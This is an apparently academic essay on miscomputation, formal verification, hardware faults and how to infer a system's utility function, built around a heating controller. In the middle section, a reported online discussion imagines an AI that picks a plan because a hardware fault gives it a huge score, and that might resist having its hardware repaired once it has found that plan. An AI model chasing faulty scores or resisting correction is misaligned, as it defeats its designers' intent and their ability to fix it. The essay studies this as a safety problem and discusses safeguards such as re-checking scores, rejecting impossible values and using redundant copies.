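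Specifications can also be wrong. In 1950 Alan Turing distinguished errors of functioning, in which the hardware fails to carry out its instructions, from errors of conclusion, in which the machine carries them out properly but still doesn't do its job. *Miscomputation* (Fresco and Primiero, 2013) expanded this into a taxonomy of errors at every stage from the designer's intention to the running machine. An error is conceptual if the requirements contradict each other, material if a program fails to meet its specification, and performable if faulty hardware causes it.

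The controller can go wrong in all these ways. A designer who asks for a room that is always at 20°C and never uses fuel has made a conceptual error. The score of 116 for a room at 160°C is a material error, because the chip followed the program but the program didn't follow the formula. The flipped bit is a performable error. An engineer who wants to know whether the controller "computed the right function" has to say which standard it should meet, since the score for 160°C is right according to the program but badly wrong according to the formula.

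Giuseppe Primiero has criticised Turner for comparing one specification with one artefact at a time, which prevents him from tracing a single failure to several levels at once. Buda and Primiero add that users have their own requirements, which may compete with the specification. A tenant who always wanted 22°C could complain about a controller that meets its specification.

Kripke's problem also returns here, because somebody has to interpret the symbols in a specification. Nothing on the sheet of paper rules out reading the minus sign as "quinus". This seems tolerable for engineering, since any other sentence has the same problem as the designer's formula, and engineers rarely disagree about what a minus sign means for ordinary temperatures. But people can use the specification to decide which outputs are errors only if they already share a way of reading it.

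### A gate that follows its new rule

Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, denies that a faulty machine computes anything incorrectly. His example is an AND gate, which should output a 1 only if both inputs are 1. We can suppose that each input is 0 or 1 volt, and that the gate outputs a 1 if they add up to more than 1.5 volts. If wear lowers this threshold to 0.5 volts, a single input of 1 is enough, and the component has become an OR gate.

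Dewhurst accepts that the worn gate has malfunctioned. But he holds that a physical system follows a rule just by responding as its structure makes it respond. The gate does this as reliably as it ever did, so it computes OR correctly. In an earlier paper, *Mechanistic miscomputation*, Dewhurst argued only that a machine in good physical order can't miscompute because of a programmer's mistake. The later paper extends the argument to broken hardware, which leaves design errors and hardware faults but no distinct category of computational error.

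On this view, the controller with the stuck bit correctly computes U′. The view works less well for the momentary flip. A worn gate has a new structure, and we can say what it would do with inputs it hasn't received, but a cell that one particle has disturbed once doesn't follow a new rule. Chalmers's requirement that a system's states lead reliably from one to the next would also keep the flip from counting as computation. It seems better to say that the controller was computing U except for one step, when it wasn't reliably computing anything.

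Dewhurst also discusses Chris Tucker's distinction between a mechanism's proper function, which depends on its history or its designer's intentions, and its actual function, which depends only on its physical structure. For Tucker, a miscomputation is a mismatch between the two. Dewhurst accepts that such mismatches explain what people usually call miscomputation, but would reserve the word "computation" for the actual function. Their disagreement looks mostly verbal, since both would say that the controller's proper function is U and its actual function is U′. We need U′ to predict whether the controller will heat tonight, and both functions to decide whether to send it back to the shop.

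### What a proof covers

Designers can prove mathematically that a program meets its specification and that the machine code matches the program. CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, and seL4, the core of an operating system, are two well-known results of such work.

A compiler translates source code into instructions for a chip, and it can introduce errors. CompCert's *Context and motivations* cites a group that spent two and a half years feeding random programs to C compilers. The group reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler it tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. A designer could prove that the controller's source code maximises −|x − 20| and still end up with a chip that does something else.

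CompCert's developers proved that whenever their compiler turns a source program P into machine-level code C without reporting an error, the observable behaviour of C is one of the possible observable behaviours of P. P may have several because the C language leaves the order of some calculations open. Observable behaviour includes the program's inputs and outputs, its access to devices such as a sensor or a valve, and whether and how it stops. It doesn't include speed or memory use, so a controller that opened the valve far too late could still satisfy the theorem.

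The developers split the proof into 13 parts, one for each stage of the translation, and checked it with a program called Coq. In each part, they showed that the stage preserves behaviour for every possible program and every possible run. Together, the 13 results imply that the whole translation preserves behaviour.

A designer can then define Spec as the set of behaviours in which the controller opens the valve exactly when heating has the higher score.

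1. A proof about the source code shows that every possible behaviour of P is in Spec.
2. CompCert's theorem shows that the behaviour of C is one of the possible behaviours of P.
3. So the behaviour of C is in Spec.

The proof does not extend to the finished machine code. CompCert's developers say it covers about 90% of the compiler's algorithms but leaves out some early processing and the final assembling and linking.

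seL4, the core of an operating system, decides which programs may use which parts of memory. Its developers proved that its C code behaves exactly as its specification requires and, for some chips, that the binary code implements the C code. They also proved that under this specification, a program cannot change data it has no authority to change. If the controller shared its chip with a program that draws the display, for example, a correctly configured seL4 would prevent the display program from overwriting the 20.

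seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind all of this. The hardware must work as the formal model predicts, about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (for ARM chips) and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct, and devices that can write directly to memory must not overwrite the system. The developers say their predictions don't apply if the hardware is faulty or a cosmic ray changes the memory.

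The record since 2009 fits this well. The seL4 developers report no functional correctness defects in about 10,000 lines of verified code, but small defects in every class of code that the proofs assume is correct. These are the developers' own figures, but the contrast is hard to explain unless the proofs help prevent defects.

A proof of this kind shows that if the chip behaves like the model, the machine computes the specified function. When a particle flips the top bit of the idling score, the proof is still valid, but its condition is false, so it implies nothing about what the controller will do. The philosopher James Fetzer made this objection to program verification in 1988, arguing that although one can prove things about a program, only tests can show whether a physical machine runs it properly.

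### How often chips go wrong

Engineers have known about flipped bits for decades. *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Repeatability* (2024), a survey of research computing, reports that they first blamed particles from impurities in the chips' packaging, until a 1996 study found that environmental radiation was the main cause. These errors are isolated and temporary, like the one at 6:03. They are rare on any one chip but add up in large machines. The survey puts the average time between failures at a few hours for machines the size of the supercomputer Frontier, which has 8,699,904 cores.

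More recent findings look more like the stuck bit. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes an investigation that Facebook began in 2018 into processors that return wrong results without reporting an error. Its engineers identified hundreds of these processors and found that some of the errors were repeatable and came from the characteristics of the chip rather than from radiation.

*Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) measured how often such chips fail. The median defective processor produced 820,000 incorrect outputs per billion hours of checking, or about one every 51 days. The researchers also checked 1% of the running time of thousands of machine-learning training jobs. The median for defective chips running those jobs was 916,000, or about one every 45 days. Chips that had failed once tended to fail again.

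These rates apply only to chips that the researchers already knew to be bad, so we can't multiply them by the number of chips in a data centre. They are still relevant to the dispute over miscomputation, because some faulty chips seem to depart from their specifications in a regular way, and it makes sense to ask what those chips compute instead. If every hardware error were unpredictable, a faulty machine would have no actual function worth describing.

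### Different answers from healthy chips

A machine can also depart from the designer's mathematics when all its chips are working. A language model, for example, gives a score to each possible next word, and at "temperature zero" the program always picks the word with the highest score. The same question can still get different answers, although one would expect the same answer every time.

One cause is rounding. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 100 and four 0.4s to get a word's score. If it starts from 100, each step gives 100.4, which it rounds back to 100, so the total is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 1.6, and then 101.6, which it rounds to 102. Another word with a score of 101 would win in the first case and lose in the second. Real chips keep more digits, but the same thing can happen when two words have nearly equal scores. Servers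 often process many people's requests together, and the number of requests can affect the order in which a chip adds numbers. Once one word differs, the rest of the answer may differ too, because the model scores each word based on the words before it.

Calling this a malfunction would be odd, because the designer's formula uses exact numbers, no chip can store them all, and the program doesn't fix the order of addition. The specification the machine meets permits several answers, much as CompCert's theorem allows C to have any one of P's possible behaviours. So a designer who writes "the highest-scoring word" hasn't always picked out a single word. Buda, Manganini and Primiero (2025), in *A Philosophical Framework for Data-Driven Miscomputations*, have begun to extend the taxonomy of errors to systems that learn from data.

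### A search that finds the fault

Hardware errors matter more when a program is searching for the highest score. The person who started an online discussion about AI safety raised this worry by imagining an AI that runs through every plan it can think of, calculates the utility of the resulting world, and keeps the plan with the highest number. Ordinary worlds score between 0 and 1. But suppose the description of one world, W, happens to trigger a hardware fault when the AI evaluates it, so that the chip returns 999,999,999. The AI will choose the plan that leads to W, even though the designer's formula gives W an ordinary score.

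The main critic replied that an agent has no motive to tamper with its own utility function, since it would then do worse by its current function. The proposer answered that the AI doesn't tamper with anything, because its code stays the same throughout and it only evaluates W as it would any other world.

The critic then asked how the AI would compare X, a world in which it keeps the faulty hardware, with Y, a world in which somebody has repaired it. The faulty hardware gives a wrong score only for W, so it scores X and Y correctly. Y is better on the designer's formula because an AI with working hardware won't end up pursuing W, and the AI should therefore want the repair.

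This is a good argument, and the proposer accepted most of it, but the outcome still depends on timing. The AI will fix the fault if it thinks about repairs before it comes across W. If it comes across W first, it already has a plan worth 999,999,999, which a repair would make it give up. A more capable AI would notice sooner that its hardware needs attention, but it would also search through worlds faster, so the proposer saw no reason to assume that the repair would come first.

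Another participant thought that people were using "the utility function" for three different things:

- the function as specified, which gives W an ordinary score
- the function as run on hardware, which gives W a score of 999,999,999
- the function as passed to the optimiser, meaning whatever the designer hands to the search procedure to maximise.

On this view, the problem arises only if the designer makes the mistake of passing the hardware's version of the function to the optimiser. The proposer agreed, but knew of no planning method that avoids this. Programmers write a scoring routine and give it to a search procedure, which receives whatever numbers the routine returns. If the AI instead had to work out which function to pass, it would need to run another search on the same hardware.

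The participant who drew the distinction answered that a search procedure has only the numbers to work with and no information about the chip, so it would need a description of the hardware to look for hardware faults. The faulty result also depends on what the chip was doing beforehand, so it isn't a function of the scored world alone.

### Trying the replies with numbers

It is true that a search procedure that only sees scores can't aim at a fault, but it may not need to. Suppose it scores a billion plans, and each score has a one-in-a-billion chance of a random error. The probability of at least one error is:

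1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63

Not every error affects the choice. In the controller's format, a negative score has eight bits that could flip, and only a flip of the leftmost one makes the score positive or zero. If all eight are equally likely to flip, the chance that some plan wrongly gets a large score is about 1 − e^(−1/8), or 0.12, which is still high for a component that is wrong once in a billion times. A program that looks for the maximum would select the wrong score and act on it, whereas one that averaged the billion scores would hardly be affected, because one such error would move the average by about 0.0000001.

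Random errors are easy to deal with, however. The program can score the winning plan again before acting on it, and a second error on the same plan has a chance of only about one in a billion. It can also reject impossible scores. No temperature deserves more than 0 under −|x − 20|, so a score of 125 must be a mistake. (This check misses some faults. If the heating score changes from 11111111 to 11111011, it falls from −1 to −5, which is a perfectly ordinary score, and the controller idles.)

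The critic's main suggestion was redundancy. Suppose three copies of the hardware score each plan and the program goes with the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then the vote fails only when at least two are wrong:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

When p is one in a billion, this is 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ per plan, and the chance of any failure among a billion plans is about three in a billion.

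But the error in the proposer's example is systematic. W triggers the fault every time, so scoring it again gives the same result, and three identical copies would agree on 999,999,999. If even 1% of errors affect all three copies at once, the vote fails with a probability of about 10⁻¹¹ per plan, and the chance of a failure among a billion plans rises to about 1%. The critic recognized this problem and proposed copies that differ in low-level details, so that an input that causes an error in one copy is unlikely to cause the same error in the others.

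The risk from W depends on how rare such inputs are. If one world description in 10¹⁵ triggers a fault, a billion random tries have about a one-in-a-million chance of finding one. A cleverer search won't necessarily do better. Many search procedures improve a good plan little by little, and the worlds similar to W have ordinary scores, so nothing would lead the search towards it. This counts against the proposer's assumption that a more powerful optimiser would find W sooner, though the argument doesn't cover an AI that could study its own chip. One participant thought hardware faults were a very small part of the danger from AI, and attributed at least 80% of it to people not knowing how to design a safe system.

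Any function has to run on something, so designers can't pass the specified function itself to the optimiser, though the complaint that they shouldn't pass the hardware's version is right in spirit. They can instead treat the chip's output as a reading of the specified function, just as a sensor's voltage is a reading of the temperature. Suppose only one plan in a trillion is really as good as a certain score suggests, while faults give that score to one plan in ten billion. A plan with that score is then about a hundred times more likely to have got it from a fault than to be that good, so a program that takes this into account will check before acting.

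In the definition "The controller picks the plan with the highest score", "score" could mean the number the formula gives or the number the chip returns, and these differ once a bit sticks. If the designer means the chip's number, replacing the faulty chip changes the controller's utility function from U′ to U, so the instruction "take no action that would change the controller's utility function" forbids the controller from asking an engineer for the repair. If the designer means the formula's number, the function was U all along, and the controller may ask for the repair.

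## Can behaviour or a physical description settle which utility function a system has?

Suppose a house's new owner wants to replace the old heating controller with a machine that has the same utility function, but the specification sheet is missing. Neither watching the controller for a few winters nor having an engineer trace every wire would be enough to identify that function without further assumptions.

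### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered how much an observer could learn from behaviour in the best case, where the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation, including those that never arise. The observer tries to split this policy into a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation, and serves as a utility function here. The planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all the agent's skill, mistakes and biases. A pair fits if p(R) is the agent's policy.

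The controller's policy is to heat whenever its model predicts a temperature closer to 20°C for heating than for idling. At least three pairs fit this policy:

| Planner | Reward for a predicted temperature x | Rewards when heating leads to 21°C and idling to 17°C |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the plan with the highest reward | U = −\|x − 20\| | −1 and −3, so it heats |
| Picks the plan with the lowest reward | −U = \|x − 20\| | 1 and 3, so it heats |
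| Ignores the reward, and picks the plan that ends closer to 20°C | −x (the colder the better) | −21 and −17, but it heats anyway |

The pairs also agree on all other predictions. If somebody turns the dial down to 18°C, we replace each 20 with 18 (in the bottom row, this changes the planner), and the three pairs again predict the same behaviour.

The planner in the bottom row would work with any reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use this fact to prove their first theorem, that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. Observers can't resolve this ambiguity about the reward function by watching the agent in more environments, because they already know everything it would do. Watching the agent in more environments can resolve some other ambiguities about rewards, and some, such as the choice between U and 2U + 100, are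 harmless.

The choice of pair matters once the owner gives the reward function to a new boiler that maximises it. Suppose the boiler can bring the room to 20°C or 35°C. If it maximises U, it will choose 20°C. If it maximises −U, it will choose 35°C, where −U is 15 rather than 0. If it maximises −x, it will avoid heating the house whenever it can.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure this kind of loss as regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best policy for the true reward function. They cite an earlier theorem showing that, for any policy, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the maximum possible regret. For example, suppose each of two options could be worth anything from −1 to 1. A machine that picks one could have a regret of 2. If it tosses a coin instead, its expected regret is at most 1, and no other strategy has a lower worst case.

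### Simplicity leaves a tie, or worse

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest pair doesn't help settle which utility function a system has. They define the complexity of a pair as the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

Suppose a planner and a reward function together produce a system's policy. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns the shortest program for this pair into a program for the policy. A little more code gives a planner that ignores its input and always returns that policy, along with a reward function that is 0 everywhere. This new pair is therefore only slightly more complex than the simplest pair that produces the policy. The same is true of a planner that takes the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for anything else. This last pair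 is much like Dewey's O-maximizer.

The other result is that simplicity can't distinguish a sensible reward function from its exact opposite. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that flips the sign of the reward function and then does what p would do. If p and a reward function R fit the agent's behaviour, then −p and −R fit it as well, because the two changes of sign cancel out. The program for the new pair is only a couple of short instructions longer.

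These results depend on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character. They hold for languages that can express steps like flipping a sign in a short program. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures of complexity that include running time, but these don't rule out a planner that ignores its reward function, because it takes no longer to run than the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because an opponent could propose a planner that ignores the reward in half of all situations and a reward function tailor-made for the other half.

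They also argue, without proving it, that the sensible pair for a human being is *more* complex than the silly ones. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of somebody's preferences has to include the size of every bias like this, and judgments about which choices are irrational differ between cultures and sometimes within the same person from day to day. The argument doesn't apply to the heating controller, because "pick the highest score" and −|x − 20| are about as short as any description of what it does. Simplicity therefore doesn't distinguish U from −U for the controller, and for a person it may favour a wrong answer.

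Yet people judge each other's preferences all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions", or beliefs about which goals are likely and which ways of pursuing them are reasonable, and that nobody could learn these from observation alone.

### Opening the casing

The engineer has more evidence than the controller's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a very good hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been playing confidently. She calls rather than folding. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his confidence that he will. For this hand, the two reward functions are negatives of each other. If we could see that Alice's algorithm estimates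 her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, we would conclude that she wants the money. If the algorithm instead estimates this chance from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is *below* one half, we would conclude that she wants to flatter Bob.

This only works if the variables in Alice's algorithm mean what their names suggest, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out. An engineer who opens the controller has the same difficulty. If she finds a routine that stores −1 for heating and −3 for idling, and a circuit that picks the larger number, then the planner that ignores its reward is no longer plausible. But many programmers would instead store 1 and 3, call these numbers costs, and have the circuit pick the smaller one. That machine matches the middle row of the table, yet it would be absurd to say that it wants the room to be far from 20°C and is extremely bad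 at achieving this. The difficulty arises because nothing in the silicon labels the numbers as costs.

So the engineer needs a rule for getting from a mechanism or a pattern of behaviour to a utility function. Researchers have proposed several.

### Who would have put it there?

Preference utilitarians hold that we should satisfy preferences as far as possible. In *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, Oesterheld (2015) wanted a way to find the preferences of any physical object, so that one could add them all up. He models the world as a cellular automaton, a collection of cells, each in one of a few states, with a rule that gives the collection's next state. An object, or "structure", is a pattern of states on some finite set of cells.

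Oesterheld treats a utility function u as a hypothesis about where the structure came from, namely that somebody who wanted to maximise u chose it. Bayes' theorem then gives:

P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) × P(u) / P(structure)

Here P(structure | u) is the probability that an approximately rational chooser with goal u would pick this structure at this time. The prior P(u) is higher for utility functions with shorter descriptions. If exactly one candidate function is correct, P(structure) is the sum of P(structure | u) × P(u) over all the candidates.

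For the heating controller, suppose the chooser could install this controller, a box that always heats, or a box that never heats. Suppose also that the probability of picking the controller is 0.8 for somebody who wants the room near 20°C (U), 0.1 for somebody who wants it far from 20°C (−U), and 1/3 for somebody who doesn't care. If these goals are equally plausible beforehand, then given that the chooser picked the controller, the probability of U is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.33), or about 0.65. The probability of −U is about 0.08, and that of indifference is about 0.27.

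The rule also gives little weight to goals that almost any object would serve. Many objects increase entropy, for example, so someone who wanted more entropy would have no particular reason to pick this one.

Oesterheld's rule breaks the tie between U and −U by assuming that the chooser is approximately rational, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. Oesterheld describes the priors as subjective and says that the calculation has no "actual utility" to discover, because only the structure exists. He admits that nobody could carry out the full calculation, which covers all possible utility functions and, in the real world, would require information about every particle. It would also require an agreed theory of rational choice.

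The world model sets the level of description. Somebody has to specify its cells and their laws before the calculation starts, and the prior then depends on how long it takes to write a goal in those terms. A formula for the sensor's voltage might well be shorter than one for the temperature of the room. The rule gives a separate answer for every finite set of cells, including half the chip, or the chip together with the boiler, so it doesn't require anyone to draw a boundary around the controller. But an owner who asks about "the controller" still has to say which set that is.

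### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, asked whether we should describe a system as having a goal at all. They describe a device by a direct rule from its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by the utility function it optimises. Each description starts with a probability of one half, and they update it on the system's behaviour:

P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

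M_agent is the probability of the observed outputs, averaged over the agents under consideration, with each agent weighted by its prior probability. M_device is the same average over devices.

A test of this method used a triangle that moves around a grid with four coloured balloons. Each possible agent wants to reach one of the balloons, and each possible device chooses a move based on its last move and what is in front of it. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device description was nearly 300 million times better. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description was over 900 times better. The agent description was also better, by about 100,000 to 1, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device description was better for that run until the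 possible agents included some that sometimes switch goals.

Orseau and colleagues, following Dennett, put the thermostat on the "knife edge" between the two descriptions, because "if it's cold, heat" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the target". We can see how sharp this edge is by applying their method to the controller. Suppose it makes ten decisions, five when the room is cold and five when it is warm, and always picks the better plan. As they do in their experiment, we treat all error rates from 0% to 100% as equally likely. An agent with the goal U would then make all ten choices correctly with a probability of 1/11. A device with separate error rates for cold and warm rooms would do so with a probability of 1/6 × 1/6, or 1/36. If U is the only goal we consider, then:

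P(agent | behaviour) = (1/11) / (1/11 + 1/36) ≈ 0.77

But if we also consider three goals that fit badly, such as making the room as hot as possible, and give all four the same prior, the result falls to about 0.45. The controller goes from probably an agent to probably a device because of three goals that it doesn't have. (With many more decisions the agent description would win either way, though only because we gave the device two error rates to learn and the agent one.)

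This method also can't distinguish U from −U when there are only two plans. An agent with the goal −U and an error rate of 100% would make the same ten choices, again with probability 1/11.

Orseau and colleagues assume "a clearly identified system" with a sequence of inputs and outputs, so here too somebody must first choose the level of description. For a controller, they must decide whether the input is a temperature or a voltage, and whether the output is a signal to the valve or heat in the room. They must also decide how to weigh goals against rules. Orseau and colleagues note that if devices are penalised for running time but agents are not penalised for planning, everything may look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the penalty for the length of a utility function, which seems reasonable but is clearly an adjustment by hand.

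### Scoring a goal by how well it predicts

In place of a choice between two categories, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose a score, which they call maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. It measures how much a utility function helps us to predict a system's decisions. To make predictions from a utility function, they need a model of an imperfect agent. For a single decision, the model picks plan d with this probability:

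π(d) = exp(β × EU(d)) / Σ exp(β × EU(d′)), summed over all available plans d′

EU(d) is the plan's expected utility, and β measures how reliably the agent picks better plans. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it comes closer to always choosing the best plan. Of all the choice rules that reach a given average utility, this one is the most random, so it assumes nothing about the agent beyond its level of success.

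The score compares the best of these models with random guessing:

MEG = (average log probability of the actual decisions, using the best β) − log(1 / number of plans)

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can go towards some cheese or away from it. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, it scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. If it always goes towards the cheese, it scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. The heating controller always picks the plan that ends closer to 20°C, so it also scores 0.69 for U. It scores 0 for the goal of making the room as hot as possible if it heats in half of its decisions and heating always adds the same number of degrees.

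The controller also scores 0.69 for −U, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues prove that U and aU + b always get the same score if a isn't 0, so no system can score differently for U and −U. They defend this by arguing that a system that does extremely badly by some standard is no more likely to be doing so by accident than one that does extremely well. They also mention that the score could be made negative whenever the system does worse than chance. The controller would then score −0.69 for −U, which would favour U over −U, but this amounts to deciding not to count anti-rational planners as pursuing their rewards.

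Before calculating the score, somebody has to draw a causal model and choose the decision variable and the variable that the utility function depends on. On ordinary evenings, the controller will score 0.69 whether that second variable is the sensor reading or the room temperature. Candle evenings can separate the two scores only if the model contains so many of them that heating would be the better choice whenever the sensor reads 20°C. The maximum score also rises with the number of decisions. The controller can score at most 0.69 if we describe an hour of heating as one decision, but up to 41.6 if we describe it as sixty one-minute decisions.

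### Rewiring the boiler

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that we shouldn't judge a system only by what it does. They define an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. A rock of the right size can block a pipe perfectly, but it isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't grow if the pipe were wider. They say the agents-and-devices comparison could misclassify the rock as an agent, because it ignores what the rock would do with a different pipe.

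The test for adaptation uses a mechanised causal model. An ordinary causal model of the controller has an arrow from its decision D to the room's temperature X, and another from X to the score U. The mechanised version adds a variable for each of D, X and U, called its mechanism, which sets how that variable depends on its causes. The mechanism of D is the controller's decision rule, the mechanism of X is the way the boiler affects the room, and the mechanism of U is the target on the dial.

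An experimenter changes one variable at a time, holds all but one of the others fixed, and draws an arrow to the remaining variable if it responds. An arrow from the mechanism of U to the mechanism of D means that the decision rule changes when the target does. The experimenter then makes two checks to find out whether the controller adapts its rule because of what its decisions lead to. The rule should still respond to the target after the experimenter removes any effects the score has on other things, and it should stop responding once the controller's decisions have no effect on anything. If the arrow passes both checks, Kenton and colleagues call it terminal, and they label D a decision and U the utility it serves.

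The score in our model has no further effects, so the controller passes the first check. For the second check, we can disconnect the valve, leave the controller running for a month, and then turn the dial. If its model of the room is fixed, it still predicts 21°C for heating, so its rule changes with the dial as before. It fails the check and is not an agent. But if it learns its model from experience, by then it will predict the same temperature for both plans. Turning the dial then gives it no reason to adopt a different rule, so the arrow is terminal, and the controller is an agent with the utility U.

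Kenton and colleagues argue that a thermostat alone isn't an agent, because if somebody replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would operate as before and make a cold room colder. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat *together with the process that created it* is an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The trained policy is frozen and won't adapt, but the training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment.

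The procedure provably finds the correct diagram, given certain assumptions. Agents must be able to respond to every change the experimenter makes, choose the best available policy each time, and break ties consistently. The experimenter must also be able to set each mechanism in any way. The assumption that agents choose the best policy excludes the anti-rational planner from the start. The procedure identifies the variable that the controller's decisions serve, but it doesn't discover that the controller is trying to raise U rather than lower it.

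The modeller's choice of variables sets the level of description. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, the modeller also has to label by hand which variables are mechanisms. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a learning system in which one part chooses actions and another predicts their rewards. A detailed diagram of this system contains two agents with different utilities, and a coarser diagram contains only one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider both diagrams accurate.

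### Starting from the programs

All these methods start with a system someone has already picked out, or with a fixed description of the physical world. Kosoy and Appel try to start with less in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Their theory builds on infra-Bayesianism, which modifies Bayesian decision theory for cases where the true environment may not fit any hypothesis the agent can consider (AXRP podcast, 2021). An embedded agent is always in this position, because it can't contain a complete description of an environment larger than itself.

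A hypothesis in this theory is a pair (Φ, Θ), where Φ is a finite set of possible physical states of the universe and Θ is a joint belief about the physical state and the results of computer programs. Kosoy and Appel apply an operation called the bridge transform to the hypothesis to determine roughly which programs the universe is running.

Somebody who hasn't done the sums may not know whether the planner will return "heat" or "idle" for a given pair of predictions, even though the answer is a matter of mathematics. If they believe that the valve will open if the answer is "heat" and stay shut if it is "idle", then on their hypothesis the physical world depends on the planner's result, which suggests that the world is running the planner. Nobody would expect a rock on the windowsill to be any different if the planner's answer were "idle", so the rock isn't running it. The theory can't use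 ordinary probabilities here, because the bridge transform would then imply that more or less every program is always running, which is close to what Putnam said about the rock.

On this approach, the heating controller should count as running its planner, but also the routine that subtracts 20 from a number, and perhaps a program that updates the display. We then have to find out which of these programs are agents and what their utility functions are. This requires separate assumptions about planners, because we can know that a program is running without knowing whether a number inside it is a reward or a cost.

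The theory relies less on a chosen physical level of description than the other approaches do. The agent's prior covers hypotheses with many different sets Φ, so nobody has to decide in advance whether the world consists of voltages or particles. However, the set of programs and the prior over hypotheses are still inputs. In a discussion of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, one reader asked what Φ adds if the agent can remove it before working out its losses.

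The original theory also restricts which utility functions an agent can have. Under its monotonicity principle, an agent can never consider it bad for one more program to run, so the theory cannot represent someone who hopes that nobody will ever simulate a suffering animal. According to a later review of *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, the strongest objection to the theory arises from this principle. *Non-monotonic infra-Bayesian physicalism* offers new definitions that don't require it.

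### Does the answer depend on a frame of reference?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel et al., 2025) argues that no method could avoid such inputs, because whether a system has agency depends on the choice of reference frame. The paper uses a thermostat as its example. It starts from a standard definition, under which an agent must be a distinct individual, be the source of its own actions, have goals or norms, and be able to adapt.

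Applying each condition to the heating controller requires a decision. We could draw its boundary at the casing or include the boiler. The source of its actions could be the planner or the person who set the dial. Dewey's construction gives it a goal whatever it does, so we need a standard for which goals count. When it heats on a cold night and idles on a warm one, we could say that it adapted or that it followed the same rule both times. Abel and colleagues expect other definitions of agency to require similar choices.

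*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) criticises MEG on conceptual and technical grounds and similarly concludes that goal-directedness "cannot be measured objectively". It also finds that researchers who look for goals inside a system have trouble saying what would count as one. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations.

A defender of objective measures can reply that a fact may depend on a frame of reference without being a matter of opinion. A train can move at 100 km/h relative to the ground and 0 km/h relative to its passengers, and anyone who gives a different number for either speed is wrong. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues give two verdicts on the thermostat, one that includes its designers and one that excludes them, and an experiment could show either to be false.

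The defender can add that choosing a frame doesn't make every interpretation possible. *Bayesian Agents in a Physical World*, a project at the Earth-Life Science Institute (ELSI) in Tokyo, uses "interpretation maps", which turn a system's physical state into an agent's beliefs and goals. Its researchers note that some systems have one or more consistent interpretations, while others have none. Which interpretations a system allows would then be an objective fact about it, even if the choice among them is up to us.

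This seems a good reply to the claim that agency is purely subjective, but it helps less with finding a single utility function. Physicists can convert speeds between frames, but nobody seems to have a formula for converting a MEG score of 0.69 for one causal model into a score for another. The tie between U and −U also remains after the observer has chosen a frame by settling on the variables, the boundary and the timescale. Only an assumption about the planner will break it.

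The new owner of the old heating controller already knows that people buy these boxes to keep rooms comfortable. The owner can therefore assume that the planner is roughly rational, describe the controller in terms of temperatures, and order a replacement that maximises U. With an unfamiliar machine, the owner wouldn't know what it was for, and couldn't learn this from a longer record of its behaviour.

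## How do the goals of a machine's parts relate to the goal of the whole?

When the heating controller's planner picks "heat", another part of the program has to move the valve. This valve subroutine receives a commanded position c, between 0% (shut) and 100% (fully open), and reads the valve's actual position p from a sensor. It then runs a small motor until the two match. We can describe it as maximising this function:

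V = −|c − p|

The subroutine has no variable for room temperature, but V still does well on the counterfactual tests. If someone changes c to 40%, the motor stops at 40%, and if someone then pushes the valve away from that position, the motor brings it back. Turning the dial from 20°C to 18°C affects the subroutine only if the planner sends it a different command.

### A perfect valve in an overheated room

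Suppose the planner predicts that heating will bring the room to 21°C and idling will leave it at 17°C, and it commands the valve to open. Then the sun comes out, so heating would now bring the room to 26°C and idling would leave it at 20°C. The planner sends a command to shut the valve, but the message gets lost.

| Situation | Valve | V | Room | U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy, command is "open" | Open | 0 | 21°C | −1 |
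| Cloudy, command is "open" | Shut | −100 | 17°C | −3 |
| Sunny, old command is still "open" | Open | 0 | 26°C | −6 |
| Sunny, old command is still "open" | Shut | −100 | 20°C | 0 |

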